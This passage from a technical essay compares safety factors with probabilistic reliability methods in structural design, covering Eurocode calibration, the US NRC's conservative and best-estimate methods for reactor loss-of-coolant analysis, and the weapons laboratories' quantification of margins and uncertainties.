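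Some of the allowance is already in the characteristic value. With a ζ of 0.10, the strength that 95 percent of specimens exceed is 0.848 times the median. Dividing the median by 1.19 gives almost the same strength, so the partial factor on the characteristic strength would be about 1.01. This helps explain why the Eurocode factor for the yield strength of steel is 1.00, which adds no margin of its own. Köhler and colleagues put the characteristic strength at 0.83 of the mean, a value that only about one specimen in 10,000 falls below, and the bending formula adds another 15 percent on average.

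The Eurocodes usually include model error in the partial factor for strength and set the characteristic value of the model uncertainty variable θ to 1. The Probabilistic Model Code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) is more explicit, giving separate distributions for loads, materials and model uncertainties. Engineers can use these to calculate the reliability index β directly or to check the factors in an ordinary code.

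Combining model error with other uncertainties in one factor has led to the same confusion as with the aircraft factor. Eurocode 2, the standard for concrete, applies a factor of 1.5 in most of its formulas, whether they rest on well-understood physics, like those for bending, or on curve fitting, like the one for shear in beams without shear reinforcement. To compensate for using the same factor, committees adjusted a coefficient in the shear formula. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, found that background documents and experts contradict one another about which uncertainties the 1.5 was meant to cover.

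### Calibrating a code

To calibrate a code, engineers choose a target β, decide how many partial factors to allow, and list the structures that the code will govern, weighted by how common they are. They design each structure with a trial set of factors, calculate its β from the full distributions, and adjust the factors to minimise

Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> (β<sub>k</sub> − β<sub>target</sub>)²

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of structure *k*. Some engineers use a function that penalises a shortfall more than an excess, because a collapse costs more than surplus concrete.

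Slobbe and colleagues calibrated formulas for shear in concrete beams without shear reinforcement and found that the factor in the current Eurocode 2 was about 20 percent too low. The best factor was 1.53 for a modified version of the Eurocode formula and 1.36 for the fib Model Code formula, which needed a smaller factor because it predicted the test results more accurately. At the same target β, an engineer using the more accurate formula can count on about 13 percent more strength from the beams on average. Unlike NASA's model uncertainty factor, these factors were set by comparing the formulas with tests.

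Köhler and colleagues examined 810 design situations covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. With the existing Eurocode factors and the most demanding of three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average reliability index β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. But individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000.

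Much of the spread in the reliability index β came from using one factor of 1.5 for all variable loads, although snow and wind are much harder to predict than the weight of furniture and people. When Köhler and colleagues allowed a separate factor for each type of variable load, the calibration gave 2.35 for snow, 1.94 for wind and 1.60 for furniture and people, and lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

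### Margins that shrink with information

All of this assumes that the engineer knows the distributions. In practice, engineers estimate them from a limited number of samples, so aircraft designers use a conservative material strength called a basis value. They calculate it by testing specimens and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average strength. They choose the multiple so that, with a stated confidence, at least 99 percent of the material is stronger than the basis value. US rules also require them to multiply the limit load by a safety factor of 1.5.

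In *Cutting the Double Loop*, del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino (2018) tested how well this procedure controls the probability of failure. They simulated the design of a hollow cylinder in tension whose strength and load both varied by 10 percent, and repeated the sampling and sizing 1,000 times. The cylinders were much heavier than necessary when the target reliability was 99 percent, but failed orders of magnitude more often than intended when the target failure probability was 1 in 10 million.

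With unlimited samples, the strength that 99 percent of the material exceeds is 0.767 times the mean, so a safety factor of 1.5 makes the finished part's average strength 1.5 / 0.767 = 1.96 times the average load. With normal distributions, that gives a β of 4.35 and a failure probability of about 7 in a million, whatever the designer's target. This is well over a thousand times lower than a target of 1 in 100 and about 70 times higher than a target of 1 in 10 million. The strength value and the safety factor are both conservative, but neither is based on the target, so the design matches it only by chance.

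Inserting the estimated mean and standard deviation directly into the formula for β does not solve the problem. It gives the right design on average, but when the samples happen to be stronger than the material as a whole, the part comes out too weak. Del Rosario and colleagues propose a "precision margin", which must improve reliability when data are short and fall to zero as they accumulate. In one version for the cylinder, the margin on the limit is

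1.645 × 60 / √*m*

megapascals at 95 percent confidence, where 60 is the standard deviation of the strength and *m* is the number of specimens. Twenty-five specimens give a margin of about 20 megapascals, and 100 give about 10.

They obtained better control by adding the margin to the required reliability, which ensures that the design meets the target at the chosen confidence. But for the target of 1 in 10 million, the required reliability exceeded 100 percent in some simulations with fewer than 50 specimens. The designer can take that as a sign of too little data to support the target. These margins cover only the error from a limited number of samples, not errors in the formula for the cylinder's strength.

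Price, Balesdent and colleagues (2019), in *Safety-margin-based design and redesign considering mixed epistemic model uncertainty*, set a margin for model error instead. They run a fast model and a more accurate one on a few designs and fit a statistical surrogate to the differences. For any new design, the surrogate gives a best estimate of the fast model's error and a standard deviation σ for that estimate. The designer then requires the predicted distance from the limit to be at least *k*σ. The margin is in the units of the limit and is larger where the two models have been compared on fewer nearby designs.

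Price and colleagues used the example of a 10-inch beam whose tip may move by at most 0.00225 inches. The simpler model ignores shear deformation, which matters in a beam this short, and the accurate model includes it. They compared the two models for four beam sizes, each under four loadings. They also replaced the random loads with fixed values at about the 96th and 99th percentiles, so that the margin had to cover only the model error.

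They then optimised the margin together with a later test, in which the accurate model is run on the chosen beam. In the plan they studied most closely, the initial margin was only 0.71 standard deviations. The designer would redesign the beam if the test result was more than 0.89 standard deviations worse than predicted, or more than 2.25 better. There is about a 5 percent chance of an error between 0.71 and 0.89 on the bad side, which would exceed the margin without triggering a redesign. A redesigned beam gets a margin of 3 standard deviations, but the standard deviation is smaller by then because the test has improved the surrogate.

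A full simulation gave 93 to 95 percent confidence that the final beam would reach a β of 3. The designer had a 19 percent chance of having to strengthen the beam, which would add about 2 percent to its cross-section, and a 1 percent chance of being able to trim it by 6.4 percent. The small initial margin was acceptable only because a test followed. The "truth" in this example was another model that the designer could run. Neither σ nor the margin would cover an error that both models shared.

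### Whether a failure probability is the right target

The case for replacing safety factors starts from the claim that design should aim at an acceptable probability of failure. The hangers are a good argument for this, because they have the same safety factor of 2 but failure probabilities of 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> and 1 in 80. Cost is another argument. Vrouwenvelder describes the simplest form of the optimisation, in which the designer minimises the building cost plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, a sum she cannot calculate from a safety factor alone.

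The sum also shows that the acceptable probability should depend on how much extra safety costs. The Eurocode target of 3.8 rises to 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and falls to 3.3 where they would be slight, but it does not vary with the cost of strengthening. Vrouwenvelder adds that the standard leaves open whether economics or human safety determined the target, and he considers the question unsolved among code writers. An engineer who replaces a traditional factor with a traditional β still has to judge how safe the structure should be, although setting β is a more sensible way to do so.

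Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, object to the probability of failure as a measure because an overload of 0.01 kN counts the same as one of 100 kN, and a near miss counts as a complete success. They prefer measures that include the size of the failure, such as the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes. This is a good reason to look beyond the probability of failure, but it does not support safety factors, which also compare a design with a single sharp limit.

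### Whether model error can have a distribution

Replacing safety factors also requires a distribution for model error. Engineers have one for concrete beams and bonded joints because they can break hundreds of specimens and compare each result with its prediction. For this comparison, the test must measure the quantity that the formula predicts, here a force, and the tests must resemble the structures in which engineers will use the formula.

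Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that such conditions often fail to hold. They consider probabilistic assessment useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure. They think safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, which would include the last three of Hansson's five sources of failure. They conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

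Bayesians reply that a probability can be a degree of belief, which engineers update as evidence arrives. JCSS's *Annex D* takes this view and rejects the idea that a calculated failure probability predicts how many structures will fall down, since that would require a stable world and far more data than anyone has. JCSS concedes that data are often scarce, but points out that they are equally scarce for the engineer who picks a safety factor. Both methods require judgement, and a probability distribution at least makes it explicit. JCSS claims only that careful probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions, provided that the intuitive part is not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic.

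This answers the complaint that engineers have no right to write down a number. It does less to show that the number is good enough to set a design by. Say an engineer has achieved a β of 3.8 with the ratio of 2.34, and believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the formula omits something that halves the strength. If it does, the ratio falls to 1.17 and the part fails with a probability of about 24 percent. The total failure probability is then

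0.00007 + 0.001 × 0.24 = 0.00031

which is more than four times the target, and most of it comes from the guess. Had she guessed 1 in 100, the total would be about 1 in 400, and had she guessed 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 10,000. She has no test results that would tell her which guess is right, because the omitted effect is by assumption one that nobody has looked for.

Doubling the strength would restore the original β if the omitted effect were real, and the engineer can see that without assigning the effect a probability. In this sense, Doorn and Hansson are right that safety factors handle dangers without meaningful probabilities. But she still has to guess how large the effect might be, and whether doubling the strength is worth the cost depends on how likely she thinks the effect is. Her decision therefore implies a belief about that likelihood, even if using a safety factor lets her avoid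 stating it.

Even where data exist, the calculated failure probability can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose the load on a part has a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN, and the part breaks at exactly 176 kN. If the load is normal, β is 3.8 and the failure probability is about 7 in 100,000. If the load is lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 640, some 22 times higher, and a heavier-tailed distribution could make it higher still. JCSS acknowledges that results can be very sensitive to this choice, and that settling it would take an unrealistic amount of data. It therefore standardises the distributions so that designs can be compared on the same assumption, though that assumption may still be wrong.

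Ditlevsen (1997), in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, shows that two probabilistic codes that are about equally justifiable can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude because their conventions differ. He concludes that the profession needs one standard code, with formal values for the cost of failure. A β calculated under one set of conventions should therefore not be compared with a target chosen under another.

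JCSS also considers a formal reading, on which the probabilities have no meaning outside the procedure and the procedure only has to produce, on average, the same designs as its successful predecessor. It prefers the Bayesian reading because engineers want to update the numbers and use them in decisions. But the Bayesian reading also relies on calibration to common practice to keep its intuitive part from being biased. Reliability-based design thus takes its overall level of safety largely from structures designed with the old factors. But most structures never collapse, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out, so engineers generally do not know how much strength those structures had in reserve.

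The probabilities in the JCSS code exclude gross errors, such as a designer misreading a drawing, and JCSS names these errors as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates. Vrouwenvelder says that a Bayesian approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still rely on quality assurance to catch mistakes and on robustness to limit the damage from whatever they overlook. A robust building does not collapse when it loses a column, and engineers can require this without knowing what might destroy the column. Leading practitioners of the probabilistic method therefore accept much of Doorn and Hansson's conclusion, although they use robustness and checking where Doorn and Hansson would use safety factors.

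### Whether calibrated factors cost less

Supporters of calibration also claim that it achieves the same safety with less material. The reasoning is sound for a whole stock of buildings, because if the reliability index β ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, some structures contain material that would prevent more failures in other structures. Köhler and colleagues call this inefficiency a major obstacle to sustainable construction.

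They did not calculate how much material their factors would save, and the saving would depend on the mix of loads. For a heavy roof whose characteristic load is 90 percent permanent weight and 10 percent snow, the design load is 1.35 × 90 + 1.5 × 10 = 136.5 under the present factors and 1.19 × 90 + 2.35 × 10 = 130.6 under the calibrated ones, about 4 percent less. For a light roof with 30 percent permanent weight and 70 percent snow, the design load rises from 145.5 to 200.2, or by 38 percent. The owner of the light roof would pay for this increase, which brings an unusually risky design up to the target.

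The estimated risk of such a roof depends on the assumed distributions. Köhler and colleagues note that engineers have used versions of the Eurocodes with different average β for about 20 years, and that nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result. They advise caution about the absolute values of β and put more trust in how β differs between design situations. That is reasonable, but the calibrated factors depend on the same assumptions. For example, the factor of 2.35 for snow reflects a coefficient of variation of 0.26 for the error in the snow load model.

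A better model can also make a calibrated factor too small, because it removes what Teichgräber calls hidden safety, such as the margin in the joint whose old formula overstated the stress. But it also reduces the uncertainty, which raises β. Calibration can balance the two effects because the mean and the scatter of θ are separate numbers. In the steel example, a new bending formula with a mean θ of 1.00 instead of 1.15 would need a ratio of about 2.34 even with no scatter, compared with 2.1 for the old formula.

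### Safety factors as decision methods

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. They hold that safety factor rules are decision methods, which are procedures for choosing what to do, as distinct from criteria of rightness, which are standards for judging whether a choice was correct. A driver who stays three seconds behind the car in front is using a decision method. She has no time to weigh the probability of a crash against the value of arriving early, and trying to would make her drive worse. Her rule is good if following it leads to roughly the same choices she would make by weighing the two correctly.

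On this view, a factor of 1.5 was only ever a quick way to reach an acceptable design, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is the true measure of safety. A calibrated partial factor is also a quick way to reach an acceptable design. The code committee does the probabilistic reasoning once for a large class of structures, and the engineer only has to multiply by the factors and compare the results. The argument for replacement therefore shows that safety factors should not be treated as a standard of safety, but it does not show that engineers should stop using them as a tool.

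The reconciliation works best where a calculation supports the rule. Clausen and Cantwell recognise that many factors have no such support. People adjusted them over the years in response to failures and new research, and the reasons are sometimes lost. These factors may still contain knowledge, and Clausen and Cantwell say they do not know how good new statistics must be to override a factor with a long history. They also stress that people use these rules when they have to give an answer and cannot wait for better information. Anyone who relies on a rule then takes an "epistemic risk", meaning she does not know how large a danger she is accepting.

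Their invented example from toxicology shows that a safety factor can be less cautious than it looks. The highest dose without observed harm in a rat study is 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight, and the usual factor of 10 for differences between species gives a safe human dose of 0.4. Statistically, however, the highest harmless dose for rats could be from 2 to 7.3 milligrams, and humans could be from 0.22 to 13 times as sensitive as rats. Combining the two ranges puts the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams, with at least 90 percent confidence. A regulator who applies the factor would therefore approve a dose of 0.3 milligrams, which the data cannot show to be safe.

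## Conservative models and best estimates with uncertainty added

A toxicologist who divides the harmless dose for rats by 10 applies a safety margin to the study's result, so anyone can see how large the margin is. An engineer can instead build caution into the calculation by choosing pessimistic inputs and equations, then compare the result directly with the limit. Nuclear engineers have used both methods to analyze the same accident, and US regulations still allow either.

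### A reactor that loses its coolant

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but the fission products keep decaying and give off heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. In the first phase, blowdown, the water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break. Emergency pumps and pressurised tanks then refill the bottom of the reactor vessel, and in the reflood phase the water rises through the core. If it arrives too late, the hot cladding reacts with steam. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat, and can make the metal so brittle that it shatters when the cold water reaches it.

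Engineers judge the emergency cooling mainly by the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature any part of the cladding reaches. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated value to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Plant owners must analyse a range of pipe breaks, up to one in which the largest pipe snaps and water pours from both ends. They can't test this on a working plant, so they use a computer model to show compliance. They may use a realistic model and account for its uncertainty, or a model that follows Appendix K, a list of pessimistic requirements.

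### Pessimism inside the model

The US government issued the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models* (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system) in 1974. It requires the analyst to assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments that measure power. An owner who can show that the instruments are more accurate may use a lower figure. The analyst must also assume that the fission products give off 1.2 times the heat listed in a 1971 draft standard. Together these assumptions give 22.4 percent more decay heat than the standard predicts at the licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). The standard's figures already assume that the reactor has been running for an infinite time.

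Appendix K also prescribes equations. For the reaction between zirconium and steam, the analyst must use one from 1962 and assume that the steam never runs short. Other requirements exclude cooling that might occur. Once the code predicts that a spot on the cladding has lost contact with liquid water during blowdown, the analyst may not assume that efficient boiling resumes there before reflood, even if the calculated conditions would justify it. The calculation must also leave out all emergency water injected while escaping steam could still sweep it out of the break. If water later rises through the core at less than one inch per second, the analyst must assume that only steam cools the rods.

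According to *Item C-4*, a note by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, these requirements were meant to account for uncertainties in the data available at the time. But pessimistic assumptions add up faster than the uncertainty they are meant to cover. Suppose a realistic calculation gives 1,300 °F, and five independent, normally distributed uncertainties each shift the temperature with a standard deviation of 100 °F. An analyst who sets all five at their 95th percentiles adds 5 × 164.5, or about 820 °F, and reports 2,120 °F. However, five independent errors rarely all raise the temperature together. Their combined standard deviation is 100 × √5, or about 224 °F, so the 95th percentile is only about 1,670 °F, and the chance of reaching 2,120 °F is about 1 in 8,500.

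The regulator cannot tell from a result 80 °F below the limit that the realistic result is 900 °F below, and she cannot assume that the difference between the two is the same in every model. Nissley (2000), in *Comparison of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty and Appendix K LBLOCA Analyses*, a presentation to the NRC for the reactor maker Westinghouse, described several cases in which Westinghouse's Appendix K methods could not support the power distribution that a plant wanted. For one of these plants, another vendor had previously supported such a distribution, also with Appendix K methods. Both vendors had followed the same requirements, but these leave enough open for their answers to differ.

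One requirement can account for much of the hidden margin in a conservative model. Nissley estimated that relaxing the decay heat model in one of Westinghouse's Appendix K models would lower the calculated temperature by about 250 to 450 °F, compared with about 50 °F for relaxing the model of the reaction with steam.

By the 1980s, experiments had shown that the cladding would be much cooler than Appendix K calculations suggested. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide for plant owners, calls the Appendix K methods "highly conservative". It says they had restricted how some plants could operate and had diverted the NRC and the industry from more important safety work to analyses based on "assumptions known to be nonphysical".

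Such a model is a poor guide to an accident because it gets both the sequence of events and the temperatures wrong. A model that discards the water pumps deliver in the first seconds could mislead an engineer deciding whether to buy faster ones. Operators also need to know how long they have and which equipment matters most. In its guide, the NRC expects realistic calculations to reduce the overall risk from small breaks, partly because they give a better basis for checking the operators' instructions.

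### Testing the claim that a model is conservative

A model is conservative if its errors fall on the safe side, and which side is safe depends on what the model is used to check. Low pressure in the containment building makes steam take up more space and slows the rise of water through the core, so Appendix K requires a deliberately low estimate of that pressure. An engineer checking whether the building could burst needs a high estimate.

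Sometimes analysts don't know in advance which assumption is pessimistic. For the flow out of the break, Appendix K requires them to try at least three values of a coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and to try lower values if the highest cladding temperature seems to occur below that range. They must assume the coolant pumps are jammed if that makes the cladding hottest, and spinning freely otherwise.

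A model described as conservative can contain a part that errs on the unsafe side. The NRC had approved Appendix K models that contained the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, an equation published at MIT in 1963 whose constants come from experiments. It predicts how quickly heat leaves a surface so hot that a film of steam keeps liquid water away from it. Under some conditions it predicts too much heat transfer, which makes the calculated cladding temperature too low.

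Models approved after 17 October 1988 may not use the correlation under those conditions. Older models may keep it until changes or corrections lower the calculated peak temperature by at least 50 °F from its value on that date. Suppose the correlation makes the calculated cladding temperature 100 °F too low and the rest of the model makes it 500 °F too high. The result is still 400 °F too high, and the regulation allows the bad correlation because the rest of the model more than offsets its error. If the owner then models something else more realistically and the calculated temperature falls by 60 °F, the exemption ends.

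This trade-off is sensible as long as the surrounding pessimism is larger than the error. The 50 °F rule does not establish that, since it only stops owners from removing much of the pessimism while keeping the error. The rule does reflect the fact that an old error can become dangerous when someone improves another part of the model, as with the joint whose formula overstated the stress.

For heat transfer after the liquid has lost contact with the cladding, Appendix K now requires a comparison with experiments. A correlation must predict no more heat transfer than the average measured value throughout the range in which the analyst uses it. A correlation that matches the average exactly meets this requirement, but about half the measurements may still fall on the unsafe side of it, and the rest of the model has to compensate for them.

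### A margin on the result

In 1988 the NRC amended its rules to allow a realistic model, provided that the plant's owner estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. Engineers call this method best estimate plus uncertainty. According to the NRC's guide, a realistic model should predict the average of the experimental data rather than a bound on them. If the model leaves out a physical effect, the analyst should normally count the omission as uncertainty rather than add a deliberate bias to compensate. The analyst then puts most of the caution in a margin on the output, where a reviewer can see it.

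The guide accepts a probability of 95 percent, given that the accident has happened. In the simplest version, the analyst justifies a normal distribution for the peak temperature and adds two standard deviations to the best estimate. If the standard deviation is 200 °F, the analyst adds 400 °F. The 95th percentile would need only 1.645 standard deviations, or 329 °F, and the other 71 °F allows for doubt about the distribution.

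Many analysts instead run the code repeatedly. They list the uncertain inputs, such as the initial power and the heat conducted across the gap between pellet and cladding, and give each a probability distribution. For each run, a computer draws random values for all the inputs at once. Analysts usually aim to meet the 95/95 criterion, which requires a bound that they can be 95 percent confident lies above at least 95 percent of all possible results. The NRC's simple version doesn't require a confidence level, but sampling makes one necessary because a small number of runs may happen to miss the hot cases.

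It turns out that 59 runs are enough. Let *T* be the true 95th percentile of the code's results, which the analyst does not know. Each random run has a probability of 0.95 of coming out below *T*. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them do so is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, and

0.95<sup>58</sup> = 0.0510, 0.95<sup>59</sup> = 0.0485

With 59 runs, there is less than a 5 percent chance that every result is below *T*. The analyst can therefore be more than 95 percent confident that the hottest run is at or above *T*, and she compares that run with the limit. Engineers usually credit this method to the statistician Samuel Wilks. It works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution, which makes it attractive for slow codes with dozens of inputs.

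However, the hottest of 59 runs is usually well above the 95th percentile. If the results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 °F, it typically overshoots the percentile by about 125 °F. An analyst can also meet the 95/95 criterion with the second-hottest of 93 runs, which typically overshoots by about 90 °F. Like the precision margin of del Rosario and colleagues, this surplus compensates for having few samples and shrinks as the analyst collects more.

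The rule holds only if she fixes the number of runs beforehand and keeps every result. If she dismisses the hottest of the 59 as a numerical glitch and uses the second-hottest, her confidence falls to 80 percent. The input distributions must also be right, because drawing many values from a distribution that is too narrow does not correct it.

The largest assumption is that the code represents the reactor accurately. The 59 runs sample the code's predictions, so they contain no information about the reactor beyond what the analyst put into the code and its inputs. If the code omits an effect that makes the cladding 300 °F hotter in every accident, all 59 results are 300 °F too low, and so is the bound. Running the code 5,900 times would only estimate the wrong percentile more precisely, much as O'Hagan's analyst became more certain of the wrong constant for a machine with friction.

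### How much uncertainty Westinghouse added

Nissley gave results from an earlier best-estimate analysis of a plant similar to one that Westinghouse was then studying. The median peak cladding temperature was 1,562 °F and the 95th percentile was 1,892 °F. The allowance for uncertainty was therefore 330 °F, and the 95th percentile was 308 °F below the limit. The median was 638 °F below the limit, nearly twice the allowance.

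If the distribution were normal, the standard deviation would be about 200 °F and the chance of exceeding 2,200 °F in the accident about 1 in 1,400. That probability is not very reliable, because the 95th percentile gives little information about the shape of the distribution further out. Westinghouse also had a commercial reason to favour the method, because it let plants run with power distributions that the company's Appendix K models could not support.

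A low best estimate can be misleading without its uncertainty. Nissley noted that "best-estimate" calculations in the 1980s often gave about 1,000 °F, but that they frequently ignored equipment failures, assumed a favourable distribution of power in the core and made no allowance for uncertainty. A demonstration analysis for the NRC did include the uncertainty, though it still used a fairly mild power distribution. It gave these peak temperatures:

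| Phase of the accident | Median | 95th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | 1,162 °F | 1,447 °F | 285 °F |
| Early reflood | 978 °F | 1,399 °F | 421 °F |
| Late reflood | 758 °F | 1,336 °F | 578 °F |

Medians alone understate the importance of late reflood. Its median temperature is about 400 °F lower than blowdown's, but its 95th percentile is only 111 °F lower. Adding blowdown's 285 °F allowance to the late-reflood median would give 1,043 °F, almost 300 °F below the late-reflood 95th percentile. The uncertainty grows as the accident goes on, probably because the conditions in each phase depend on what happened in earlier phases.

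In Westinghouse's analyses up to 2000, the 95th percentile temperature during reflood was 300 to 600 °F above the median. This range is wide enough to determine whether a plant passes. With a median of 1,800 °F, adding 300 °F gives 2,100 °F and adding 600 °F gives 2,400 °F. Engineers therefore cannot add one standard margin to every best estimate for this accident.

### Where model error enters

An analyst using Appendix K relies on the extra heat and the omitted cooling to outweigh the model's other errors, instead of estimating those errors. The main attraction of this approach is that it can cover errors nobody has identified, and the later experiments suggest that the margin was ample for the effects they tested. But the analyst can't tell from the calculation how large the margin is or how much of it has been used up by an error like the one in the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation.

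The realistic method estimates model error by comparing the model with experiments. The analyst can represent the error in a heat transfer equation by a random multiplier based on test results, much as structural engineers use θ, and sample it along with the other inputs. The 59 runs then account for the error to the extent that the tests resemble the reactor. NASA's model uncertainty factor for spacecraft loads serves a similar purpose, but it is a fixed number.

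The NRC's guide lists several ways the tests differ from the reactor. Most of the facilities are much smaller than a power plant, so the analyst has to show that the error does not grow with size. Most full-system tests use electrically heated rods, which provide no data on decay heat or the behaviour of real fuel. A code may also predict the right peak temperature because two errors cancel, and they may not cancel in another plant. The NRC therefore asks analysts to check other quantities too, such as the amount of water left in the vessel after a small break.

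The realistic method is better where good tests exist, because they provide a basis for the size of the margin. Without such tests, Appendix K may protect the plant from a surprise that the realistic method would miss, but nobody chose how much protection it gives. Switching from Appendix K to the realistic method gives up some of this accidental protection in return for knowing more about the margin that remains.

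Under either method, the Code of Federal Regulations requires owners to estimate how much each change or correction alters the peak temperature, and to add up the sizes regardless of direction. If one correction raises the temperature by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 60 °F, although the predicted temperature is unchanged. Anything above 50 °F counts as significant, and the owner must report it within 30 days. The total is a useful record of how wrong a model has been because corrections in opposite directions don't cancel out.

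Neither method covers errors in the limits themselves. The 2,200 °F limit and the companion limit on oxidation depend on an understanding of when cladding becomes brittle, and a perfect temperature prediction would not help if that understanding were wrong. Research since the original rule has found further ways in which cladding can become brittle, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria. Fuel fragments can also escape through burst cladding, which the current regulations do not explicitly address.

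One petitioner asked the NRC to replace the limits on temperature and oxidation with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 percent for small breaks and 10 percent for large ones. Westinghouse and Framatome, another reactor company, were among those who opposed the change, according to an NRC notice (2025). The 2,200 °F temperature limit was still in the regulations in July 2026.

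### The rule in late 2026

That month the NRC proposed a third option. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would keep the 95 percent probability level for breaks up to a "transition break size". For larger breaks, which the NRC expects to occur less than once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation, owners could meet relaxed criteria. The option would require that the fuel stay in a shape that water can cool and that cooling continue for as long as necessary, instead of setting one temperature limit for all fuel. Applicants would work out the temperature and other limits for their own fuel, so they would have to justify those limits as well as their predictions.

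The proposal would also let owners change some analysis methods without asking the NRC first, if they follow an approved programme for testing models and quantifying uncertainty. The NRC would then review the process for establishing that models are credible instead of reviewing each model individually, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

The ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, describes draft guidance that keeps conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. For rarer events, analysts would use best estimates, evaluate the main uncertainties and look for cliffs, where a small change in conditions causes a sudden loss of function. The committee supports reducing excessive conservatism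 but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses.

The proposal does not seem to have become law yet. The NRC had scheduled the final rule for 23 November (*Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but in July its chairman expected the commission to review it around the end of the year or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulation that the NRC had finalised under the executive order behind the overhaul. For now, owners still choose between Appendix K and a realistic model, with the same limit of 2,200 °F.

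The relaxed treatment of large breaks would depend on another model, which predicts how often pipes fail. Its estimates assume that owners continue to inspect the welds about as often as they have in the past, and the NRC says the effect of longer intervals is unknown. The NRC would therefore require owners who choose the new option to keep inspecting a sample of welds in the largest pipes.

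## Comparing the margin with the uncertainty when full tests are impossible

Reactor engineers cannot break the largest pipe of a working plant, but they can compare their codes with experiments in smaller facilities. Engineers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories could no longer run whole-system tests after a moratorium on nuclear explosions took effect in 1992. The laboratory directors must still tell the government every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable. They rely on computer simulations, records of old tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the judgement of experienced designers. In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), according to the National Research Council, which reviewed it at Congress's request. For each critical step in a weapon's operation, the laboratories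 compare the margin *M* with the uncertainty *U*.

The old test records contain too little relevant data for ordinary statistics. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues reviewed the framework in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), a report for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They count nearly 1,200 US tests since 1945, but these served many purposes and mostly measured overall results, so few provide evidence about any one function of any one design. By the rule that gave 59 runs for the reactor code, engineers would need 459 tests of the same design with no failures to show 99 percent reliability with 99 percent confidence.

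### Gates and cliffs

Eardley and colleagues use a petrol engine to explain the method. A spark ignites the fuel in a cylinder only if its energy exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, the fuel releases nearly the same energy however strong the spark, and below it, almost none. A graph of energy released against spark energy therefore has a cliff at the threshold. Eardley and colleagues call this step a gate, because the rest of the engine depends only on whether the fuel ignites.

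An analyst normally estimates the effect of an input error by multiplying the error by the slope of the output at the design point. This method fails when the error is large enough to carry the input past a cliff. Suppose the engine's nominal spark is 50 millijoules (mJ) and the threshold is 20 mJ. The curve is almost flat at 50 mJ, so the method predicts that a spark 35 mJ weaker would make almost no difference, but a 15 mJ spark would not ignite the fuel. In QMU, the engineer instead works out how far the nominal value is from the cliff.

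Katz (2014), in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*, uses a simplified model of ignition to show why this distance matters. Heat from the reaction speeds it up, while the burning region spreads out and dilutes the fuel. The fuel disperses before much of it reacts if the starting temperature is low, but nearly all of it burns if the temperature is high. Near the boundary between these outcomes, small changes in the starting temperature or in other parameters, such as the reaction rate, greatly change the energy released. Far from the boundary, the same changes make little difference.

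An engineer who keeps a design well away from a performance cliff is less exposed to errors in parameters she measured badly or never considered. This is the best argument for expecting a margin to cover some model error. The argument fails if the model is so wrong that the real cliff is where she put the design.

Katz's other example is a copper rod under tension, where the equations have no solution beyond the cliff because the rod breaks. At twice the force that first stretches the rod permanently, another 2 percent of force lengthens it by about a third of a percent of its original length. At 2.8 times that force, another 2 percent lengthens it by about 6 percent and brings it to its breaking point.

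### Several meanings of the same ratio

Suppose that the energy of the spark is uncertain by *U* = 10 mJ. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty:

*M* = nominal value − *U* − threshold = 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 mJ

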